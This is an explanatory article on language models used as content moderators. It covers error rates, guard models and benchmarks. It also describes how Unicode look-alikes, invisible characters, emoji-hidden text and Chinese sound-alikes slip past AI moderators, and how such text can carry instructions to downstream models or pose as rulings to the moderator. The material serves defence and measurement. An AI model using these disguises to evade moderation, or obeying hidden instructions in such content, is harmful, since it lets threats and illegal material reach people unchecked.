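# Language models as content moderators and the disguised harmful content they miss

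## How a language model moderates content, and what it can fail to see

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online service against the service's rules, then removing it, limiting its reach or leaving it up. Social networks, marketplaces, games and chatbots all do some moderation. Large services could not do it all by hand, so software makes most of the decisions and people handle the cases it cannot settle. For years that software was mainly word lists and classifiers, which are programs trained on examples to sort posts into categories. Operators are now adding large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and in some places using them to replace the older tools and human reviewers.

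A moderator model is a language model that reads content and judges it against a written policy. It handles context far better than a word list does, but it processes text as computer data, whereas a person sees it on a screen. Someone who wants to sell illegal drugs or pass on a threat can exploit this difference by writing the message in a form that the intended reader can decipher but the model does not recognise. Such a message is smuggled content. Whether it gets through depends on the whole moderation system, not just the model.

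### One post on its way through the system

Suppose someone posts an advert for illegal pills on a large social network. The network first runs the checks that need the least computation. One compares the words with a list of banned terms. Another, hash-matching, computes a short digital fingerprint of the post or its image and compares it with those of content the network has already removed. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, a paper from Spotify, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) compare these early tools to a find-and-replace command and note that small changes easily got round them.

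Even near-copies are hard for software to classify correctly. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes three images: a false headline about public health, a screenshot of it that includes a computer's menu bar, and a version in which two changed words make the headline true. A person can tell them apart at a glance. Matching software with an aggressive setting removes the true headline along with the false one, but with a cautious setting it doesn't recognize the screenshot as a copy.

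If the pill advert matches nothing, a classifier or a moderator model assesses it. At Meta, this model only makes a prediction, and a separate enforcement system uses the prediction to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or queue it for human review. Thresholds on the model's score determine the action. For example, an operator might remove everything that scores above 0.95, publish everything below 0.40 and send the rest to human reviewers. Lowering the upper threshold removes more harmful posts, but also more harmless ones.

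Where to set the review band depends partly on money. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), Bachar, Levi and colleagues treat the choice as cost minimisation, weighing the cost of a wrong automatic decision against the cost of a reviewer's time.

Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by researchers at Google, divide a language model's work in moderation into four stages: producing labelled examples, detecting abuse in live content, supporting human review and appeals, and auditing the system for bias and drift. They find that running a large model on every post at the detection stage is often too slow and too expensive. Platforms therefore tend to let small, fast classifiers settle the easy cases and keep the language model for the harder cases of sarcasm, cultural nuance and complicated harassment. If harmful content is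 disguised well enough to look plainly harmless to the small classifier, the more capable model may never receive it.

### From word lists to written policies

A keyword list contains only strings of characters, so it cannot distinguish a slur from a complaint about one. Whoever maintains the list has to think of every spelling in advance.

A trained classifier can generalise to new posts, but it learns the rules indirectly, from labelled examples. Policy staff write guidelines, annotators apply them to thousands of posts, and training adjusts the model's weights until its output agrees with the annotators' labels. The model never receives the policy text itself, so when the policy changes, somebody has to label posts again under the new definitions. According to Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, this has historically taken weeks or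 months.

The operator of a moderator model puts the policy into the prompt, the text the model receives as input, along with the post. Palla and colleagues call this policy-as-prompt. The operator can then change the rules by editing a document. Willner, whose company Zentropi develops such a product, reports that he built a working filter for requests to undress real people in photographs in about an hour, though he had not tried it on a second set of data. Zentropi's model has 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and returns a label in under a fifth of a second on one consumer graphics card.

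Language models are attractive as moderators because platform policies are long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy, 9,400 in X's, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's. Few human reviewers can hold 26,000 words of rules and exceptions in mind for each post. A language model can process them all every time, although it may still fail to apply them.

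Palla and colleagues point to evidence that superficial choices in a prompt, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs or changing the capitalisation, can alter a model's output. A large set of labelled examples averages out individual labelling mistakes, but a badly phrased rule in a prompt affects every decision that depends on it. Trained classifiers also remain competitive where an operator can afford the labels. OpenAI released a freely downloadable moderator model and acknowledged in the accompanying report, *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model reasoning directly from the policy, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power.

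Guard models are a related tool. They are usually smaller general language models that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, only to classify content as safe or unsafe. Developers often use one to check both what a user types to a chatbot and what the chatbot answers. Meta's Llama Guard family is the best-known example. Several guard models also accept a policy in the prompt, but their fine-tuning can be hard to override. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports an extreme case from an experiment with five policies of differing strictness. A model that the researchers fine-tuned on the policy that allowed every image then called everything safe, and scored zero under the other four policies.

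### Where moderator models are at work

The largest known deployment is at Meta. In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce content rules on its apps and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools are built on large language models. Meta says they work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. People still make the final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts and on reports to the police. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta also says that the systems can follow changing code words, slang and emoji meanings, which is directly relevant to catching disguised content, but it gives no measurements to support this claim.

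Moderation at Meta has shifted quickly from people to language models. Citing the Financial Times, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that language models had already taken over half of all requests for human review, and that Meta plans to raise the share to 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Meta says the reason is quality. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes a company statement that the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. But employees told the Guardian that the systems misjudge nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Both accounts can be true, since the average over all content can improve while results in particular languages get worse. Nobody outside Meta can check this, because,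 as Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes, the figures come from internal tests and the company has not explained what counted as an error or which languages the tests covered.

Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that Meta staff told the Guardian the company combines language models with older filtering and classification algorithms, and that even insiders find it very hard to trace the reasons for some decisions. Chatbot developers also devote a lot of computing power to moderation. In some launches, OpenAI has used up to 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

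### Three readers of the same post

A post that passes moderation can have up to three kinds of reader: the person it was written for, the moderator model that judged it, and sometimes a downstream model. A downstream model is another AI system that reads the post later, such as an assistant that summarises a discussion for a user or an agent that searches the web and acts on what it finds. The moderation failures discussed here begin when these readers get different messages from the same post.

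In the most common case, people can read the message but the moderator model cannot. The writer swaps letters for lookalikes, replaces words with emoji or puts the words in a picture. Anyone who knows or can guess the trick can read this disguised text. The model fails because it receives characters as numeric codes, and two characters that look alike on a screen can have unrelated codes. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) describes how attackers can exploit signals that are salient to human readers but that automated moderation captures only weakly. A human reviewer would usually catch such a post if the system sent it to them.

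Hidden text uses characters that do not appear on a screen but that software processes like any others. A post about gardening can therefore carry a second message that no human reader or reviewer will notice. The message is meant for a downstream model, which may take it for an instruction. Adding human reviewers does not help unless their tools reveal the invisible characters.

Content can also address the moderator itself. A moderator model receives the policy and the post as one stretch of text, and it has learned to follow instructions in text. A post can therefore include words that pose as a ruling, a reassurance or a new rule, and the model may take them as instructions where human readers would not. A keyword list doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't follow instructions. Kath and colleagues observe that such hostile inputs turn the model's instruction-following against it.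 They also cite research in which an apology in a chatbot's answer was enough to make a judging model rate the answer as safer than it was.

### Misses, false alarms and evasions

Every moderation system makes two kinds of error. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, a comparison of moderators on identical items, defines them as conditional probabilities:

miss rate = Pr(no flag | harmful), false-alarm rate = Pr(flag | harmless).

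The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the moderator passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. A third measure, the evasion rate, is the share of disguised harmful items that the moderator passes. Most papers call it the attack success rate. The figures below are invented for illustration. The disguised posts are altered versions of the same 100 harmful posts.

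| Posts | Flagged | Passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful, in plain form | 80 | 20 | miss rate 20% |
| The same 100, disguised | 50 | 50 | evasion rate 50% |
| 100 harmless | 10 | 90 | false-alarm rate 10% |

Suppose a moderator misses 20 of 100 harmful posts in plain form and 50 of them once they are disguised. The evasion rate over all the posts is 50%. If the 50 include the 20 missed in plain form, the disguise accounts for only 30 of the misses. Dividing those 30 by the 80 posts caught in plain form gives an evasion rate of 37.5%. Some studies divide by all harmful items, which shows how much harmful content an operator would let through. Others divide by only the items caught in plain form, which isolates the effect of the disguise. Both methods are legitimate, but it is a mistake to compare a figure from one with a figure from the other, and an easy one to make because papers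 often print the percentage without its denominator.

Platforms' own statistics need the same care. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That content amounts to hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of even 100 billion is 100 million. Because the percentage is based on all content, nearly all of which nobody proposed to remove, it does not show what share of removals was wrong.

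### How well the models judge plain content

Judging the effect of disguise requires knowing how moderators perform without it, and that performance varies more than a single accuracy score would suggest. Hu drew about 1,400 items from seven public safety datasets, half harmful and half harmless, and gave them to six general-purpose open models and four guard models. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones, including a slur-free statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Qwen2.5-32B, the best of the six general-purpose models, flagged 19% of the harmless items and missed 9% of the harmful ones.

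These models are small and well behind the current frontier. Testing a completely useless disguise on OLMo-2-7B would give an evasion rate of 54% across all harmful items, but zero across those the model caught in plain form. Hu also found that swapping the answer letters for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed the direction of a model's errors in 4 of 12 tests. Comparisons of content before and after disguise therefore have to use the same prompt.

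Majumdar and colleagues tested newer models on real posts. Their dataset, ModerationBench, holds 4,000 Bluesky posts in four equal groups: a random sample, posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations. Two of the researchers judged each post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. Only 2.7% of the random posts were unsafe. Bluesky's own system flagged none of the safe posts in this sample but missed 88% of the unsafe ones. Google's Gemini 3.5, with the full policy in its prompt, missed 33%, and 55% of its flags were correct. Adding the detailed enforcement rules to bare category names helped, roughly halving the number of posts that models flagged. The random sample contains only about two dozen unsafe posts, so each one moves a miss rate by some four percentage points.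 That could explain the smaller gaps between models, but not the much wider gap between Bluesky's system and the language models.

The two studies seem to disagree about guard models. All four of Hu's guards raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, though that average includes Llama-3.1-8B's false alarm rate of 85%. Two of the guards also missed many harmful items, 35% for Llama Guard 3 and 50% for ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm. On random Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues found that a newer Llama Guard did worse on both counts than the general model Meta built it from. It missed 58% of the unsafe posts, compared with 17% for the general model, and only 9% of its flags were correct, compared with 30%. Giving it Bluesky's policy narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The content probably explains much of the difference, since Hu's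 items come from safety datasets that resemble guard models' training data, while social media posts judged under a platform's own rules do not. Operators should not expect a guard model made for chatbots to moderate a social network.

The rarity of harm explains why operators cannot simply tell a moderator to flag anything odd. Take the moderator in the table, with its 20% miss rate and 10% false-alarm rate, and give it 10,000 posts of which 2.7% are harmful. It catches 216 of the 270 harmful posts. It also flags 973 harmless ones, so more than four in five of its flags are wrong. Hu expresses the trade-off as an expected cost,

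R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss,

where FA is the false-alarm rate, π is the share of content that is harmful and λ is how many false alarms one miss is worth. With π at 2.7% and λ at 1, Hu's error rates give a cost of 0.11 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.18 for Qwen2.5-32B, so the model that misses half of all harmful content comes out cheaper. Raise λ to 10 and the order reverses, 0.24 against 0.20. A service for children and a forum for adult fiction could reasonably choose different moderators.

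Human review reduces these errors only where a model tends to be less confident about the items it gets wrong. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which Qwen2.5-32B was least confident, its error rate fell from 14% to 4% on the rest. OLMo-2-7B still got 25% of the remaining items wrong when Hu did the same for it. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, found a similar difference between two models that return a decision with a confidence value. One model's confidence was useful for choosing what to review in several settings, and the other's was less useful. Smuggled content is a particular problem for this kind of review because posts reach a reviewer when the model is unsure about them, and a good disguise may remove that uncertainty.

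## How emoji and altered characters separate what people read from what a model reads

A computer stores a post as a sequence of numbers. A phone displays those numbers as shapes for a person to read, while a moderator model's software converts them into pieces of text for the model to process. Because the two conversions follow different rules, a writer can use altered letters, invisible characters or added emoji to change the pieces greatly while barely changing the shapes.

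### Code points, shapes and tokens

Modern software represents text with Unicode, a standard that gives every character its own number, or code point. The code points of "hello", for example, are 104, 101, 108, 108 and 111. The non-profit Unicode Consortium maintains the standard, and the latest version, *Unicode 18.0.0*, covers more than 170,000 characters.

To display the word, a device looks up each code point's shape in a font and draws it. Different characters can have the same shape. The Latin letter o and the Russian letter о look identical in most fonts but have different code points. One character can also have many shapes. Emoji vary the most because each phone maker draws its own, so sender and recipient can see different pictures even when nobody is disguising anything. In *Unicode Emoji* (2026), the Unicode Consortium asks designers to keep to a common core shape, so that a honey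 pot on one phone doesn't look like a sugar cube on another. It also asks them to preserve direction, because a person swimming away from a crocodile means something else when the figure faces the other way.

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build this vocabulary from strings that occur often in sample text. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or, for rare characters, only some of the bytes that store the character. Each token has its own number, and the model receives these numbers rather than the shapes of the characters. A common word such as "hello" generally needs only one or a few tokens, which will have appeared in a great many sentences in the model's training data.

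### Three ways to alter "hello"

If someone replaces the final o in "hello" with the Cyrillic о (code point 1086), the word looks the same on most screens. But the altered string is unlikely to be in the tokeniser's vocabulary, so the tokeniser has to build it from smaller pieces, at least one of which normally appears in Russian text. The altered word also doesn't match "hello" in a keyword list.

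An invisible character has a similar effect. The zero-width space, code point 8203, marks a place where a line may break and normally takes up no room. If someone puts one between the two l's of "hello", a reader still sees the same word, but the row now has six numbers instead of five. The tokeniser will usually split the word at the invisible character.

People can see an emoji but easily treat it as decoration. They still read the greeting when a waving hand appears beside "hello". The model receives the hand as additional tokens, which influence its judgement of the message along with the words. Wei and colleagues (2025) found that emoji in a text lowered detection by judge models, which are language models that rate whether content is harmful.

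A moderator can still catch harmful text when its tokens change. Models learn from text full of typing errors and decorative spelling, and a capable one can often work out an altered word. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) suggest that detectors differ in their susceptibility partly because their tokenisers have had different exposure to altered text. They also point out that a large language model can understand altered text well enough to act on it even when the detector screening its input has failed. Measuring how much accuracy a particular moderator loses requires tests on matched pairs of original and altered text.

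### Code words and text hidden behind an emoji

An emoji that stands for a word disguises text differently from altered letters. Suppose some friends agree that a cactus means "hello". When one of them posts a cactus, its code point and tokens are the ordinary ones for a cactus, so the model receives the same symbol as everyone else. But like a stranger reading the post, the model has no information about the agreement.

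Emoji smuggling usually refers to a different technique, hiding invisible text in an emoji. Some emoji can be followed by an invisible character called a variation selector, which specifies how the emoji should look. After a pencil emoji, one selector specifies a colour picture and another a plain black-and-white symbol. Only one selector is needed to set the appearance, but software can encode text in a long run of invisible characters attached to one emoji, and the screen will still show an ordinary emoji.

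Text hidden in emoji, like other hidden text, can harm people only if software decodes it or a model that later receives it acts on it. Hackett and colleagues found that detectors of prompt attacks, which are attempts to make a chatbot ignore its instructions, missed text hidden in emoji. The products they tested protect chatbots rather than moderate platforms.

An operator therefore has to decide whether it is protecting only human readers or AI models as well. A forum whose posts are read only by people loses little by ignoring hidden text, unless members use it to exchange illegal material. A service that feeds the same posts to an AI assistant has much more reason to look for hidden text.

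### What normalisation repairs

The obvious solution is to clean the text before the moderator model receives it. Unicode has a standard procedure for part of this job, called normalisation, which converts different ways of writing the same thing into one. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four versions. Forms C and D change only how the computer stores a character, while KC and KD also replace stylistic variants with plain characters.

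The conservative forms, C and D, handle cases such as an accented "hèllo". The è can be a single code point, or an ordinary e followed by a separate code point for the accent. Both should look the same, but a program comparing the code points would find two different words. Form C joins the letter and accent where it can, and form D separates them, so applying either form gives the two versions identical code points. Neither removes the accent, so if someone added it as a disguise, the word is still "hèllo" afterwards.

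Forms KC and KD go further. Unicode contains a second set of Latin letters, called full-width letters, which are as wide as a Japanese character. Form KC turns the full-width "ｈｅｌｌｏ" into "hello". It also splits the ligature ﬁ into f and i, and replaces the old long s (ſ), circled numbers and special mathematical letters with their plain equivalents. This undoes many of the fancy-lettering disguises that people can paste from a website, and the software to do it is widely available.

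But some of those styles carry meaning. Form KC drops the raised position of an exponent, so 10⁵ becomes 105. It also expands ¼ into a 1, a slash and a 4, so 1¼ becomes 11⁄4. The Unicode Consortium warns that KC and KD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". It compares them to converting everything to upper or lower case, which is useful for finding a word's core meaning but can change the text in unwelcome ways. Such changes are acceptable in a temporary copy that a moderator uses for checking, but the post's author would have good reason to object if the platform published the altered version.

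Normalisation also leaves many alterations unchanged. The Cyrillic о in the altered "hello" survives all four forms because Unicode treats it as a separate letter from the Latin o. The zero-width space survives too, as does any text made entirely of characters on a basic English keyboard, such as "he11o" with two digit ones.

If an operator normalises a post's title and body separately and then joins them, the result may not be in normal form, because an accent at the start of the body can combine with the letter at the end of the title. Software that predates a new character has no information about its equivalents and can leave it unchanged, so the normalisation software needs updating along with Unicode.

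### What look-alike tables add

For letters that merely look alike, the Consortium publishes a separate table, whose file is called confusables.txt. It links each character to a prototype, a standard representative of everything with that shape. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) explains how to use the table to reduce a string to what it calls a skeleton. A program puts the string into form D, deletes the invisible characters, replaces every remaining character with its prototype and applies form D again. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match:

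skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y).

The procedure replaces the Cyrillic о in the altered "hello" with a Latin o, so the skeleton is "hello". The version with a zero-width space has the same skeleton because the procedure deletes invisible characters. The prototype of the digit one is the letter l, so "he11o" also becomes "hello". For text that includes Hebrew or Arabic, the full procedure first puts the characters in the order a screen would show them, because two strings can look alike in a left-to-right paragraph but different in a right-to-left one.

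Converting every post to its skeleton before giving it to the moderator model would corrupt ordinary text. The Unicode Consortium firmly advises against using skeletons to normalise text, because the output can mix scripts and loses legitimate distinctions. "11 people" would become "ll people", and the Russian word сор, meaning litter, would become the English word "cop". A language model given such text would have more trouble with ordinary Russian than it had with the disguised posts.

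Skeletons are better suited to comparing text than to replacing it. An operator can compute them for its banned terms and for the words in a post, then look for matches without changing the post. Even this produces false alarms, since the Russian word for litter, "сор", would match "cop" on an English list. The Consortium designed the table to protect account names and web addresses, which are short and which an operator can restrict to certain characters. Posts are much harder to restrict, because Russian speakers need ordinary words that happen to look like English ones.

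The table is also incomplete. Each entry starts from a single character, so the table misses different sequences that look the same, such as two ways of writing the Tamil word *shri* on some common systems. A developer who blogs as paultendo put the number of characters in the table at about 6,565 in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The same developer then compared 23,317 characters across 230 fonts and reported the result in *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*. Nearly half of those 793 are vertical strokes from little-used scripts, which can pass for the l in "hello". These counts predate version 18.0 of Unicode, for which the Unicode Consortium (2026) announced significant revisions to the table, so the gap may now be smaller.

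Normalisation and the look-alike table sometimes replace the same character with different letters. Form KC replaces the long s with s, the letter it represents, while the table replaces it with f, the letter it resembles. In *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, paultendo describes 31 such conflicts. An operator that applies form KC first gets a different skeleton from one that follows the Consortium's own procedure, so the word list has to go through exactly the same steps as the posts.

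### Working through a rule for mixed alphabets

Instead of repairing a disguise, an operator can look for signs of one. The Unicode Consortium defines a simple test for words that mix scripts, which are writing systems such as Latin, Cyrillic or Arabic. The test lists the scripts in which each character can appear and takes the scripts that all the characters have in common:

R = S(c₁) ∩ S(c₂) ∩ … ∩ S(cₙ).

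Here S(c₁) is the set of scripts for the first character, and so on to the last. If R is empty, no single script accounts for the whole word, and the test flags it. In an ordinary "hello" every letter is Latin, so R contains Latin and the word passes. If a Cyrillic о replaces the last letter, the first four characters allow only Latin and the fifth allows only Cyrillic, so R is empty and the test flags the word.

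Digits, punctuation and emoji count as part of every script, so they never trigger the test. People normally write Japanese in several scripts at once, so the standard adds a combined Japanese category. The harmless strings below, all examples from the Consortium, show where the test works and where it fails.

| String | Characters in it | Scripts in common | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Latin letters | Latin | passes |
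| Сirсlе | Latin letters and three Cyrillic ones | none | flagged |
| СігсӀе | Cyrillic letters only | Cyrillic | passes |
| Circ1e | Latin letters and the digit one | Latin | passes |
| 𝖢𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾 | mathematical letters | every script | passes |
| ねガ | two Japanese scripts | Japanese | passes |
| Toys-Я-Us | Latin letters and one Cyrillic one | none | flagged |

The mixed-script test catches only one of the four strings that imitate "Circle". Form KC would convert the mathematical letters to ordinary ones, and a skeleton comparison would match the version with a digit and the all-Cyrillic version. Neither check helps with the test's false alarm on "Toys-Я-Us", where the odd letter is a joke meant to be noticed. The Consortium picked these strings to illustrate the definitions, so they don't show how often the test would be right on real posts.

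An imitation written entirely in Cyrillic is the hardest to judge, because no letter is out of place within the word. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a web address containing Cyrillic letters that resemble "circle". The letters are appropriate if the address has a Cyrillic ending, but a browser might reasonably warn people about them in front of ".com". A moderator could likewise treat a Cyrillic word as normal in a Russian sentence but check it more closely if it looks English and appears in an English sentence.

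Running the test on whole posts would flag most bilingual writing, so it makes more sense to test each word separately. The Consortium also defines looser settings. One allows Latin letters alongside Japanese, Chinese or Korean. The next allows Latin with any one other widely used script except Cyrillic and Greek, presumably because many of their letters resemble Latin ones. An operator with many Russian or Greek users can still expect false alarms, for example on words that combine a foreign brand name with a local ending.

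For these reasons, a flag is better treated as one piece of evidence than as a final decision. The Unicode Consortium describes its data on questionable characters as one factor among perhaps many in deciding whether to warn a user. A moderation system could give the model both the original post and a cleaned copy, with a note of what the cleaning changed. The model might then recognise a threat in the cleaned copy that the original concealed, and it could use the original to correct cleaning mistakes, such as an exponent turned into an ordinary digit.

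### Why deleting every invisible character does damage

Removing invisible characters can change what readers see, because many of them affect the visible characters around them. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* describes the zero-width space as marking word boundaries in languages that don't put visible spaces between words, including Thai, Khmer, Burmese and Japanese. Without it, a browser may break a line in the middle of a word, and a keyword filter may be less able to detect where words begin.

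The joiner and the non-joiner, two other characters without width, control how neighbouring letters connect. In Persian they can change the meaning of a word. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a string of letters that means "names" without a non-joiner and "a letter" with one in the right place. Removing the non-joiner from the Malayalam word for eyewitness leaves an incorrect form. The Sinhala name for Sri Lanka needs a joiner, and without it the first part of the name looks completely different and is unacceptable. If people who work only in English wrote a cleaning rule that removed these characters, it could damage millions of ordinary posts without their noticing.

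Some emoji also depend on invisible characters. A family of two adults and a child is three emoji connected by two joiners, and a black cat is a cat joined to a black square. If software removes the joiners, the family becomes three people in a row and the cat appears next to a square. The result is usually still understandable, because the Unicode Consortium recommends such combinations only where the separate pictures would also make sense.

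The loss is worse for the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which each consist of a plain black flag followed by invisible tag characters that identify the region. Deleting the tags turns all three into the same black flag, so a moderator judging a quarrel between football supporters would no longer know which country each flag stood for.

How much this matters depends on which copy of a post the operator cleans. Cleaning the published post damages people's writing. Cleaning only the moderator's copy leaves the published post intact, but the model may then read a Persian sentence about a letter as one about names. The skeleton procedure can safely delete invisible characters only because its output isn't meant for people to read.

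A better approach is to check whether an invisible character appears where it could have its intended effect. For names and addresses, the Unicode Consortium specifies where joiners and non-joiners are legitimate, such as a non-joiner between two Arabic-script letters that would otherwise connect. The Consortium expects these checks to add no significant computation because invisible characters are rare in practice.

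Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) propose a broader rule for Unicode in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*. They define an invisible character as misplaced when software cannot reasonably interpret it where it appears. A variation selector must directly follow a suitable visible character, and each such character can have only one. If a letter A has two selectors after it, the second is misplaced, and so is a selector at the start of a line. A tag character is misplaced unless it is part of a valid emoji sequence. They also regard the same joiner twice in a row as almost always an error. Much software now ignores misplaced characters, but under the proposal programs would display the symbol for a missing picture.

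This rule works well against hidden text because a long run of selectors behind one emoji breaks it from the second selector onwards, whatever the run contains, so a defender can detect the run without decoding it. The Persian non-joiner, the joined family and the Scottish flag all pass. The existing rules for tag characters also help, since they limit a valid sequence to 32 code points, including the visible emoji at the start. Operators can run these checks on incoming posts without waiting for the standard to change. They should run them before tokenising the text, because a warning symbol on a screen protects people but doesn't change what a model receives.

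Hidden characters aren't proof of bad intent. Freytag and colleagues wrote their proposal partly in response to outside specifications that would use variation selectors to attach invisible metadata to plain text. They regard that as a misuse, and they also warn that misplaced characters can conceal attacks on AI systems. The practical choice for a platform is probably to keep such characters from reaching any downstream model and judge the visible post on its merits. It would be harsh to ban an account because a writing tool left invisible labels in its posts.

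### What cleaning cannot tell a moderator

None of these methods can reveal that the friends use a cactus emoji to say "hello". Normalisation and the look-alike table leave the emoji unchanged, the mixed-script test does not flag it, and it needs no invisible characters. A program can replace the emoji with its official short name, which may help a model that handles emoji poorly, but the result is only the word "cactus". These methods also miss words inside an image, because those words have no code points until other software extracts them.

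The difficulty comes from how people use emoji, not from a defect in the encoding. People use emoji partly because they are vague, and the Unicode Consortium notes that they "add useful ambiguity to messages". Their associations also vary by place. The Consortium uses the cactus as an example, saying that people in the United States may connect it with Mexican or Southwestern restaurants and that people in Greece may not. No table could give the cactus one meaning that holds everywhere, let alone keep up with meanings that people agree on privately.

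Adding known emoji codes to the moderator's written policy helps for a while, but the policy then also covers everyone who uses those emoji literally. Suppose 10,000 posts contain a cactus emoji and 50 of them use it as a code for something illegal. A moderator that flags every cactus emoji catches all 50 but also wrongly flags the other 9,950, such as posts about gardening or travel. The code's users can switch to another emoji as soon as they notice that their posts are being flagged.

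To separate the 50 from the rest, a moderator needs information beyond the symbol itself. A price beside the cactus would suggest a sale, as would replies asking about delivery or an account that posts the same short message to dozens of strangers. A language model can weigh such evidence only if the system supplies it. Without the thread or the account's history, it often cannot tell whether a post is a greeting, a photograph caption or an offer for sale. A human reviewer who saw only the post would have little more evidence.

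## Tests that compare plain and disguised versions of the same text

To measure the effect of a disguise, a researcher has to change the disguise and nothing else. Suppose a moderator misses more threats in a set of 100 written with emoji than in a separate set of 100 written in plain words. The emoji might be the cause, but the emoji set might also contain milder threats or more slang. To avoid this problem, the researcher prepares a matched pair, a plain and a disguised version of one message, and submits both to the same model with the same policy and settings. If the model flags only the plain version, the message's subject and severity cannot be the reason, because they are the same in both.

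The comparison is fair only if both versions mean the same thing and people can still read the disguised one. A threat that nobody can decipher may well pass moderation, but it won't frighten anyone. The test also needs disguised harmless messages, because without them a model that flags everything with odd spelling would get a perfect score.

### Hate written with emoji

*Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early test of this kind, HatemojiCheck, which contains 3,930 short English statements. The main set of 2,126 statements includes emoji, which may stand for a violent verb, a group of people or an insult, or replace letters in a slur. The rest are close variants, including 588 in which the researchers removed the emoji or replaced it with words. Three annotators checked every statement, and the researchers replaced 119 that were ambiguous or unrealistic.

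Perspective, a widely used moderation tool from Google, classified 66% of the emoji statements correctly, compared with 82% of the versions without emoji. The gap was far wider when an emoji replaced the name of the targeted group. Perspective caught 14% of those hateful statements, compared with 98% when the name appeared as a word. It caught none of the 288 statements in which emoji replaced both the group and the verb or insult.

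Perspective caught 93% of hateful sentences whether or not they were followed by a cheerful emoji. But it also flagged more than half of the admiring statements about the same groups that ended in a cheerful emoji. Kirk and colleagues conclude that it was ignoring the emoji, which happened to give the right answer for the hateful sentences.

The statements follow simple templates, and the researchers intended them as a minimum standard. Comparing the matched versions shows the specific weakness of a moderator that fails, but a moderator that passes may still struggle with real posts, which are longer and messier.

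### Sound-alikes and emoji in Chinese

Many Chinese characters share a pronunciation, so a writer can replace a character with another that sounds the same, and readers can often work out the intended word. In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested this disguise alongside emoji. They took 4,582 sentences, half of them offensive, and replaced about 30% of the characters in each. Replacing more made the sentences hard to understand.

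They scored models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both misses and false alarms. With instructions in Chinese, GPT-4o scored 0.80 on the plain sentences, 0.73 with sound-alikes and 0.75 with emoji. A simple word list fell from 0.30 on the plain sentences to almost zero with sound-alikes. They also tried adding pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese pronunciation in Latin letters, because a sound-alike and the word it replaces look much the same in pinyin. On the sound-alike sentences, this helped GPT-4o slightly, but three smaller models did no better or did worse.

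F1 merges the two kinds of error, so it doesn't show how much more harmful content would get through. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) measured that directly in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*. They applied eight disguises to about 2,500 offensive sentences and had native speakers rate how readable the results were. The average was 3.9 out of 5, and the team discarded anything below 3. The table gives the share of all offensive sentences that each of four of their nine models missed with instructions in Chinese.

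| Model | Plain | Traditional characters | Emoji | Sound-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 8% | 8% | 29% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 6% | 27% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 18% | 41% | 61% |
| Qwen-turbo | 9% | 5% | 10% | 32% |

Traditional characters, which people use in Taiwan and Hong Kong, barely worked as a disguise. They produce different tokens from the simplified characters used in mainland China, but training data presumably contains plenty of both. A disguise probably works only if its tokens rarely carry the intended meaning in the training data.

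Emoji affected some models much more than others. Qwen-turbo caught almost as many sentences as before, while DeepSeek-V3 missed more than twice as many. Yang and colleagues give false-alarm rates for only two of the nine models, and Qwen-turbo isn't one of them, so it may have done well partly because it flags text readily, including harmless text.

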